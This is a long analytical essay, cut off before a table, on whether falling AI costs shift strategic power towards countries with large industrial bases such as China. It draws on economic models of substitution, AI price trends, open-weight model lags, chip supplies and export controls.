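# Cheap machine cognition and the strategic power of countries that control physical production

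## The claim, its four premises and who holds it

Machine cognition is the mental work that AI systems do, such as research, design, planning and writing software. As its price falls, economists, investors and policy analysts have begun to ask what will be scarce once it is cheap. One common answer is physical production, meaning the power stations, mines, factories, building sites and robots that make and move things, and the people who run them. Many who give that answer conclude that cheap AI will shift power towards countries with a large industrial base, above all China. Others think the country with the best AI will use it to overtake everyone else in industry as well.

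Suppose two countries use the same AI model to design a small attack drone, and both get the same good design. One country has motor plants, battery lines and workers who have assembled drones for years, and it builds a million within months. The other must first find someone to sell it motors. The countries are equal in design, so any difference in strength comes from what they can build.

The drone industry of 2026 is fairly close to this. In *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output*, Stone (2026) interviewed Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's $1.1 billion programme to create an American drone industry. Metz expects Ukraine to make six to seven million small attack drones this year, or roughly half a million a month. By February his programme will have ordered just under 200,000, which Ukraine makes in about twelve days. The leading AI companies are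 American, so a lead in machine cognition has evidently not closed the gap. The gap is partly due to demand, since Ukraine is using up drones in a war. Metz expects the United States to catch up eventually, and thinks the first 200,000 will be much harder than the expansion that follows.

### The four premises

The general argument has four premises.

1. Machine cognition becomes cheap and available to all.
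2. Cognition and physical production are complements, so cheap cognition raises the value of production.
3. Production sits in few countries and is slow to build.
4. Whoever controls production can turn it into leverage over other governments.

The case for the first premise relies heavily on open-weight models. A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Anyone with enough compute (computing power, chiefly AI chips in data centres) can then run the model without asking the developer. Most American companies keep the parameters of their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) private and sell access to the models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models are good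 enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

If this premise is false, whoever owns the best AI sets the terms on which others use it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes American AI systems instructing workers in Germany on how to make new machines, including robots, with the factories Germany already has. A single American AI company could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, even though the manufacturing happens in Germany. Several competing companies would bid the price down and leave most of the gain with the German owners. The premise therefore depends more on competition between sellers of cognition than on low running costs, and a model that is very cheap to run would not satisfy it if only one company sold it.

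Complements, in the second premise, are inputs that are each worth more when there is more of the other. A good drone design is worth more to a country with ten motor plants than to a country with one. Nearly all inputs that work together are complements in this loose sense, so the argument requires a stronger condition, which economists express using the elasticity of substitution. This measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity close to zero, because no quantity of cheap frames makes up for a missing wheel. Two brands of the same steel have a very high elasticity. When the elasticity is above 1, an input that becomes cheap takes over so much of the work that its share of total spending rises. When it is below 1, that share falls, and the scarcer input earns a growing share of income and limits output.

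Suppose design and engineering make up a fifth of the cost of a battery, and AI reduces that part to nothing. If each battery still needs the same lithium, machinery and electricity, it becomes only 20 per cent cheaper, and the whole price then goes to the owners of physical inputs. If AI instead finds a way to make the battery with half the lithium in a plant with half the machines, cognition has replaced some of the physical inputs, and people who own mines and plants may well be worse off than before. The second premise fails to the extent that AI reduces the physical inputs production needs.

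The third premise claims both that production is slow to build and that it is concentrated in a few countries, and either claim could fail without the other. Production could be slow to build but spread over so many countries that no government can withhold it. It could also be in one country today and in five within a few years, in which case the shortage, and any power that comes with it, would soon pass. The third premise is also in tension with the first, because better and more widely available machine cognition gives more help to countries that want to build factories. This makes it harder for an optimist about AI to insist that factories will remain slow to build. *The Electric Slide* (McCormick and D'Amico, 2025) offers the reply that much manufacturing knowledge comes only from manufacturing. It cites Sony, which improved the lithium-ion battery's efficiency by half while taking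 it from the laboratory to the mass market. On this view, a country without factories lacks knowledge that no design file contains. Whether factories stay slow to build depends heavily on how much of that knowledge AI could supply, which is an open question.

If the fourth premise is false, the industrial country sells a great deal and may grow rich, but its customers do not have to do what it wants. Advocates of the claim leave this premise unargued more often than the other three, partly because they use "power" to mean several things at once.

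### What strategic power means

Strategic power is a government's ability to get what it wants when other governments want something else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mainly argues that having AGI would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, and the conversion might not work. The paper lists mechanisms for this conversion, including economic growth and productive capacity, control over the information environment, and new military capabilities.

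For a dispute about factories, the distinction that matters most is between a larger share of world income, bargaining leverage, and military strength.

A country can spend its income on research, armies and allies, but ordinary amounts of income don't let it compel others. Income becomes decisive only when it is extremely large. Forethought borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and asks whether a country could gain one through growth alone, until it produced nearly everything the world produces.

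Leverage is the ability to change another government's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs, or by force. Apart from force, it has little to do with a country's size and depends on control of a chokepoint, a product or step in a supply chain that few can provide and that takes long to replace. The Netherlands has a small share of world income, but its company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought observes that an America cut off from trade would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could produce more chips. China makes 90 per cent of the neodymium magnets that turn electric motors, according to McCormick and D'Amico. This gives it power over foreign carmakers and drone makers far out of proportion to the price of the magnets.

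Military strength depends on how good a country's weapons are, how many it has and how fast it can replace them. Factories affect the last two most directly.

A country can have an enormous share of production and a disappointing share of profit. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes a Chinese growth model in which local officials earn promotion by meeting output targets and state banks keep lending, which results in duplicated investment and thin margins. The state may still have leverage if it can order all the competing firms to stop exporting. But the claim that a producing country gains when production becomes more valuable needs an argument about who keeps the money. Showing that the country also gains leverage requires a further argument about whether buyers can find other suppliers.

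### Who makes the claim

Packy McCormick, an investor and writer, and Sam D'Amico, founder of the appliance company Impulse Labs, give the fullest statement of the claim. Both have a professional interest in electrical manufacturing. They divide everything people make into three ingredients, which they call "strong complements": energy, the intelligence to decide what to do, and "action", the ability to manipulate matter. They then apply the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky's advice that a clever company tries to make its product's complements cheap, as a printer maker would want paper to cost nothing. China is strong in energy and in the batteries, magnets, motors and electronics that turn electricity into movement. On this reasoning it should want intelligence to cost nothing, and releasing open-weight models helps to lower the price. Profits would then move from AI to the products that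 contain it, so a robot maker could earn more than the company that trained the robot's AI.

They add that if American strength lies in design, software and research, then AI good enough to transform the economy turns those strengths into commodities.

This is doubtful as an account of Chinese motives. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a 2026 essay for the Asia Society, Alvin Graylin attributes the open releases to commercial competition. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Graylin has spent 35 years in the technology business, much of it building American companies' operations in China, and his explanation is the more plausible of the two. But the economic argument does not depend on motive, because cheap models raise the value of factories whether or not anyone in Beijing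 planned it.

Another group of writers makes a narrower claim, about electricity. Jeffrey Wu, a director at the investment firm MindWorks Capital, argued in the Taipei Times in October 2025 that electricity, more than algorithms or chips, will decide the next stage of the AI race. He reasons that because the marginal cost of "thought" has collapsed, people will use so much more AI that total electricity use will rise, much as more efficient steam engines once raised the demand for coal. The country with the cheapest power will then produce the cheapest intelligence. He presents electricity as the successor to coal in the nineteenth century and oil in the twentieth. By July 2026 his emphasis had moved to price. In *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, Wu (2026) describes China as wearing down the margins of premium American AI with models that are cheap and good enough for mass adoption.

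Andy Xie (2026), an independent economist in Shanghai, reaches a similar conclusion from market structure in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*. He observes that AI models are multiplying, that their performance is converging, and that building one has proved easier than people thought. He concludes that models will become interchangeable, "like steel or aluminium", and that their sellers will compete on cost. Xie takes electricity to be the main cost of running a model, so he sees the contest as one over who can generate more of it at a lower price. He puts Chinese solar power at about two US cents per kilowatt-hour. Transmitting it from the western deserts to the industrial east can easily double that, so he expects the data centres to be built in the deserts.

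Xie writes that recent releases by DeepSeek and Zhipu have eliminated the perceived gap with American models. Others who are optimistic about China's prospects do not go that far. According to a paper led by Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong, reported by Chow (2026) in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'*, the United States has the most sophisticated models and the gap is narrowing to a manageable size. Xie also treats electricity as the main cost, but it is far from obvious that electricity costs more than the chips.

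Xie and Wu are writing about electricity as an input to machine cognition, which is a different claim from saying that cognition needs factories to be useful. If they are right, China sells the cheapest AI, but what a country that buys it can do with it still depends on that country's own industry. Cheap power therefore strengthens the first premise but has little bearing on the second.

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, Elon Musk used electricity output as a proxy for industrial capacity and expected China's output to exceed three times America's in 2026. He said China would "utterly dominate" without breakthrough innovations in the United States. He sees robots as the way out, because America has a quarter of China's population and, in his view, cannot win with human workers. His company Tesla is developing a robot. American AI companies have their own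 reasons for alarm about electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning of an "electron gap" with China, which generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. OpenAI is asking Washington to speed up construction. Musk and OpenAI may be right, but both have an interest in these claims, so their statements are weak evidence on their own.

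Graylin argues that when AI is cheap and abundant, advantage passes from whoever builds the best model to whoever applies AI most effectively across an economy. He estimates that Chinese models cost about 90 per cent less than American ones and perform within a few per cent of the frontier. He also argues that deployment depends partly on factories and power stations, and notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. Li and his co-authors hold a more cautious version of the claim. They think the United States has a decisive lead in chips and AI infrastructure and China a clear one in energy and applications, and that the American advantage could erode over 10 to 20 years.

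Zhang argues that physical production also improves machine cognition, a mechanism the others mostly leave out. More than 60 per cent of the electric cars sold in China come with driver assistance, and each one records what its sensors detect and how its driver reacts. Overproduction makes the cars cheap, so they spread quickly and Chinese firms collect the data they need to improve the software. Zhang grants that China still trails in frontier models, but if she is right about the data, it may trail by less in the AI that drives cars and runs robots.

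### The opposed view

The best-known statement of the contrary position is Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, published in 2024, before Chinese open-weight models came close to the frontier. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human experts, will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists would develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. His example of technology mattering more than numbers is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

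Aschenbrenner accepted that cognition needs factories but rejected the idea that they must be slow to build. He expected AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories would multiply and growth could reach tens of per cent a year. Others call this an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. The leader in AI would then also out-produce its rivals, building "billions of drones" among other things. He also expected the leading country to be able to keep its best AI to itself if its security were far better, which contradicts the first premise.

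Yet he agreed with the industrial camp that the main limit on the largest AI data centres would be industrial mobilisation, especially power supply. He thought China might outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms.

An official American version appeared in January 2026, when the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. In it, the White House compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled away from the rest, and asks whether the leaders in AI investment, performance and adoption will do the same. The comparison can also support the case for physical production, because Britain led in coal, iron and mills as well as in invention.

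Later work has made the opposed view more conditional. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, runs thousands of simulations of two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment, hardware and capital. In some simulations, technological diffusion (the spread of a technology to others by trade, copying or theft) erodes the leader's advantage. In others, the advantage keeps growing until the follower cannot catch up. This can happen without any explosive improvement in AI, because wide deployment brings experience and income, which help to build more infrastructure. That route would suit a country good at deploying and building at least as well as one with the best model, so the result supports the American side less than it may seem to. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour, which is a large concession to AI optimists.

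Forethought's essay takes a position between the camps. It argues that a leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but probably only if it and its trading partners accounted for more than half of world output and it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. The essay tentatively forecasts that, without such an effort, most manufacturing after AGI will be outside the United States even if America leads in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are already elsewhere.

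Much of the disagreement is about whether an industrial country can obtain good enough AI before an AI leader can build enough industry. Graylin puts the Chinese lag in frontier models at two to three months. In May, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, put the lag at six to twelve months for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that building a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years. At those speeds, the industrial country catches up first. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of months could be enough if AI improves fast enough in that time, and that robots will shorten the time needed to build industry.

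## How cheap machine cognition is, and who can get how much of it

The premise that machine cognition becomes cheap and available to all combines three claims that can be true or false separately. They concern the price of a fixed level of ability, such as passing a given exam; the price of the best ability that exists; and how much cognition a country can run at once, which depends on its chips. In 2026, the price of a fixed ability is falling extremely fast and the best ability reaches everyone after some months, but countries differ enormously in how much cognition they can run.

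### The price of a fixed level of ability

The best measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the group's work, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. On the same comparison, AI has become cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did.

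The price falls fastest when an ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors can match it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives an earlier, lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. On any of these estimates, most of the fall must come from better software and thinner margins, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 49 per cent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

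Two readers who commented on Roodman and Bye's article raised objections that deserve some weight. Nils Lehr observed that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the low price is a subsidy that could end. Another reader pointed out that a firm using AI for real work also pays for failed attempts, checking and human approval, and expected the cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly than the cost of a correct exam answer. The second objection matters more for physical production, where a mistake such as a wrong dimension in a casting mould, unlike a wrong exam answer, can cost a great deal. Still, even a fivefold yearly fall makes an ability 25 times cheaper in two years, and the claim that machine cognition is quickly getting cheaper is about as secure as anything in the debate.

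### The price of the best ability

A country that competes with others may care less about the price of last year's AI capabilities than about the price of this year's, and whether anyone will sell them. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, argues that the newest capabilities will remain expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results during training. Ord thinks this works mainly by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs, and that a developer needs about 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from 100 times more output. Longer outputs add to the computing cost every time someone uses the model.

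Epoch responds that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Both positions can be true, because the newest ability may always be expensive even if each ability soon becomes cheaper. *The Price of Progress* is consistent with this, as it finds that much of the progress at the top relied on models that cost more to run.

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can keep an ability to itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, and compares the size of the gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

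Other measurements show a longer gap. In October, the best open-weight model at finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months for such abilities. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. The gap is probably shorter on public questions because developers can tune a model to them, deliberately or not.

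This is a reason to be cautious about results that developers choose to publish. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own comparison. That is an impressive score for a model anyone can download, but the private benchmarks suggest it overstates K3's ability.

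The gap between American and Chinese developers may also be growing. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, puts the Americans six to nine months ahead, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the Chinese may be up to nine months behind. Graylin's estimate of two to three months therefore looks too short.

How much a lag of this length matters depends on the task. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A model half a year behind the frontier can evidently do serious technical work. Waiting six months for a new ability is a small handicap for a factory that wants help with its production line, but it could be a large one for a government defending its networks against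 somebody who already has the better model.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) draws a different conclusion from the price figures. He points out that closed models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance, so open models are a smaller threat to closed-model developers than they appear. At the initial rate of decline, the price of a new ability falls by almost nine-tenths in six months, before an open-weight competitor arrives. But sellers may be cutting prices partly because they know that competitor is coming. And however low the price, a buyer of a closed model needs the seller's continued permission to use it, unlike someone who owns a downloaded copy of an open model.

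Developers have started to withhold that permission. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists this among several setbacks that delayed the company by weeks to months. Neither company was trying to deprive foreign industry, but the cases show that the best existing model may not be for sale at any price, and that its developer can use it in the meantime. If such restrictions lasted longer, the public price of AI would become a worse guide to what the leading country could do.

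### How much a country can run at once

A published model has to be loaded onto chips before anyone can use it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes in a compact format that uses half a byte for each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the strongest Chinese AI chip of 2026, has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least ten of them just to hold the model. Ten chips cost $200,000 at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. A company can afford that, and the ten chips will serve many users, but serving a whole economy takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

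Smaller models offer a way around this for modest needs. Epoch found in 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Almost any country can therefore have some fairly good machine cognition, but countries are unequal in how much they can get.

Suppose two countries have the same AI model, but the first has a million chips and the second has 100,000. If each chip can run ten AI agents at once (systems that carry out a task over many steps), the first country can run ten million agents and the second can run one million.

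A machine-tool maker in the smaller country needs a thousand agents for a month to redesign a gearbox. It gets the same gearbox as its foreign competitor, on the same date, because extra chips mostly add agents rather than make each one think better. The country can run a thousand such projects at once. If its factories have only 800 projects worth doing, lacking the other 900,000 chips does not hold its industry back.

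A country with a tenth of its rival's chips does badly wherever the result depends on outnumbering the rival. If the larger country assigns a tenth of its agents to search the smaller one's software for flaws, the smaller country must use every agent it has to match them. Research on the next model needs the same chips the agents run on. If the smaller country devotes half its chips to research, the larger can match that with a twentieth of its own and have 19 times as many chips as the smaller country left for everything else.

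If the cost of cognition falls 13-fold a year, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much of today's cognition after about eleven months, and the smaller country could then afford roughly what its rival can run now. It would take longer if the country kept its existing chips, since some of the fall comes from new chips and lower margins. By then the rival could run more too, and the ratio between them might not have changed. But a factory needs only enough cognition for its own work, however much the rival has. The case for physical production is therefore strongest where needs are limited like this, and weakest in contests such as cyber warfare and AI research, where a country's strength depends on what its opponent has.

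Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, applies similar arithmetic to the United States and China. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute, which would let it run about nine times as many AI workers if the two countries' models were equally good. The gain in research speed would be smaller, because researchers cannot split every problem into parts that can be worked on in parallel. A leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. He therefore considers compute a more important American advantage than the country's lead of a few months in models.

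### Who has the chips

*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on American soil, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The latest estimates compare the American share with China's. Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one, and Wang, in November 2026, at roughly seven to one. If the American share is still about three-quarters, these ratios imply that China has 8 to 11 per cent.

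A national total of computing power overstates the advantage of any single American developer. The United States divides its chips among many companies, and China could narrow the gap by concentrating its own in one project. The AI Futures Project gave this reason for expecting China to trail by only three to six months with a fifth of the American compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* confirms that the top developers use only a minority of the world's AI chips. Dividing chips among companies matters less for the use of AI across an economy, where chips are just as useful when they have many owners.

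Other countries are in a worse position than China. Germany, Japan, Brazil and India can all download Kimi K3, but in 2024 they and all other countries except the two leaders together had a tenth of the chips. To use the model at scale, most will have to rent computing from abroad, which will make them dependent on the owners of the data centres.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute, on an index that also counts memory and the speed of communication between chips. Yet Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. When supply is short, buyers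 may not be able to get as many answers as they want, even if the price per answer is low.

China makes few AI chips, and the ones it makes are weak. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power this year as the American company Nvidia. The full report from Epoch AI puts the totals at 1.5 million Huawei chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. By its estimate, Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million.

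China's immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times the domestic supply, which is implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 and a growing part of the gap to come from Huawei's weaker processors, because its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits.

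China's abundant electricity has not made up for its disadvantage in chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite pictures to estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee.

Some evidence is more favorable to Huawei. Its chips may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar, which limits some kinds of work, and it connects many more chips into one system than Nvidia does. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's hardware, even with Huawei's engineers present,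 and went back to Nvidia.

Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's output this year. China could therefore have enough machine cognition for a very large industrial economy by the end of the decade, even while remaining far behind in relative terms. The AI Futures Project concedes something similar, writing that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period of AI progress comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028.

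### What the export controls cover

In 2022 the United States began to bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Other controls restrict memory and chip-making machines. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that these measures raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60 per cent. Chinese companies are also limited by capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Dropping the controls would therefore not be enough to give Chinese companies equal access to compute.

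Loosening US export rules on Nvidia's H200 AI chip would still greatly increase China's supply of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million H200s exported to China in 2026 would provide more AI computing power than the country's own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. US policy therefore partly determines who gets compute, and a government could reverse that policy much faster than anyone could build a chip industry.

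The controls have also had three large gaps. Chinese developers smuggled in Nvidia chips, rented them in data centres abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of better American ones, a practice called distillation. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds all the compute Huawei will produce that year.

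*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved to close all three gaps at once in November 2026. Anthropic had argued for such measures, saying that compute is the most important ingredient of frontier models and that democracies should not help the Chinese government catch up. Anthropic also competes with the firms that the measures would hurt. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if their developers lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models, users in every country will wait longer for free models of a given quality.

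### Why Chinese developers publish their models

Cheap cognition for everyone thus depends heavily on companies that give away expensive AI models, and it matters whether they have a lasting reason to do so. McCormick and D'Amico's explanation is that free AI makes Chinese hardware more valuable. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, gave the same explanation in 2025, when he predicted a stream of Chinese open models.

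A machine maker can profit from paying to develop free AI software if the extra profit on its machines exceeds the development cost. Suppose a warehouse will pay $50,000 for a working robot, which requires a $30,000 machine and $20,000 of AI software. If the software becomes free, the maker can raise the machine's price by up to $20,000, or keep the price and sell to many customers who could not afford the robot before.

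But free software raises demand for every manufacturer's robots, including those of competitors in Japan and Germany. A company with 5 per cent of the market would pay the whole cost of the model and receive about 5 per cent of the benefit. The strategy therefore suits someone with a very large share of the hardware market, which describes China as a country much better than any company that publishes models. DeepSeek and Moonshot do not earn their money from selling robots or batteries. If the strategy is deliberate, the state would have to use subsidies or instructions to get them to bear a cost that benefits other Chinese firms. Srinivasan inferred such an aim from who benefits, which is weak evidence that anyone planned it.

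Graylin's explanation doesn't require such a plan, because each developer has its own commercial reason for open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different kinds of reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He described open release as more cultural than commercial, said that it attracted talented people, and thought that keeping a model closed gave only temporary protection from competitors. Liang had reason to present his company attractively, but his remark about talent agrees with Graylin's explanation.

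The shortage of chips probably gives developers another reason to publish their models. A developer that cannot buy enough compute to serve customers around the world gives up less revenue by publishing its model, and customers who download it supply their own chips. Publication also reassures foreign companies that would hesitate to send their data to China.

Openness about AI models may help a country's hardware strategy. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may share more about their models' design with Huawei than closed Western companies would, because they often publish their work and have an interest in a domestic chip industry. Huawei could use this information to improve its software, which is years behind Nvidia's, making its chips more useful to those developers. Epoch considers this process to be at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they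 can get them.

If companies release open models mainly for commercial reasons, those reasons could change. A company that publishes its models because it is behind and short of chips has much less reason to do so once it leads, and Beijing could forbid the release of models it considers dangerous or militarily valuable. Neither the company nor Beijing could take back models that people have already downloaded. If open releases stopped, other countries would still have the last published model and could run it more cheaply each year as chips improved, but they would fall further behind the frontier.

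## Why more intelligence yields less when physical production stands still

Whether cheap machine cognition makes factories more valuable depends on how far one can substitute for the other. Economists study this by modeling output as a function of several inputs and asking what happens when only one grows. Recent work of this kind supports fairly well the claim that, in the long run, more intelligence yields less when physical production stands still. It gives weaker support to the idea that this limit is close, or that factories in particular will set it.

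### Output from two inputs

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) sets out the simplest version of this argument. It starts from a distinction in robotics between intelligence and the effectors it directs. An effector is anything that changes the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. A well-directed shovel wastes fewer movements, but even a perfectly directed one can move only a limited amount of earth in an hour, and moving more requires a second shovel.

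Their formula for output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is physical production by machines and manual workers, and I is intelligence, meaning mental work by AI and desk workers. The weight τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. If today's levels of Y, P and I are all set to 1, τ is the share of today's spending that goes to physical production. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution between P and I at 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

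Take an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and give the two inputs equal weight. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

The table shows the results for various amounts of intelligence and physical production. For comparison, it also includes an elasticity of 1.33, the value Kording and Marinescu use to explore what happens above 1.

| Intelligence (I) | Physical production (P) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1.33 |
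|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 18.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.99 | 32.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 | 22.4 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 raises output by a third, but doubling it from 100 to 200 raises output by only 0.5 per cent. As I grows, the term 0.5/I shrinks towards zero while 0.5/P stays fixed, so output approaches but never reaches 2. With intelligence at 100, doubling physical production instead raises output from 1.98 to 3.92. From the same starting point, a 1 per cent increase in physical production adds 0.99 per cent to output, compared with 0.01 per cent for the same increase in intelligence.

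At an elasticity of 1.33, output has no ceiling as intelligence grows. Doubling intelligence from 100 to 200 raises output by 71 per cent, while doubling physical production raises it by only 19 per cent. The formula also implies some output with no physical production. That is impossible for batteries but more plausible for a whole economy, in which people can spend their money on software and online lessons instead of furniture.

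In practice, physical production does grow. Kording and Marinescu cite growth in American capital input of 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, and near the ceiling output can grow only about as fast as physical production does. AI would also free desk workers for manual jobs. On the paper's baseline values, moving every worker into the physical sector, with no new machines, would raise physical production by about 70 per cent. That is a one-off gain, and the model ignores the cost of retraining. Even so, a country full of office workers has a reserve of physical labour that doesn't appear in its factory statistics.

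### How high the ceiling is

An elasticity below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. If today's levels all count as 1 and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by

(1/τ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same expression for a more detailed model and use it to ask what would happen if AI could do some part of today's work without limit. Software is about 2 per cent of American output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country about 2 per cent richer, because everything software works with would be as scarce as before. The next table applies the formula to larger shares of the economy.

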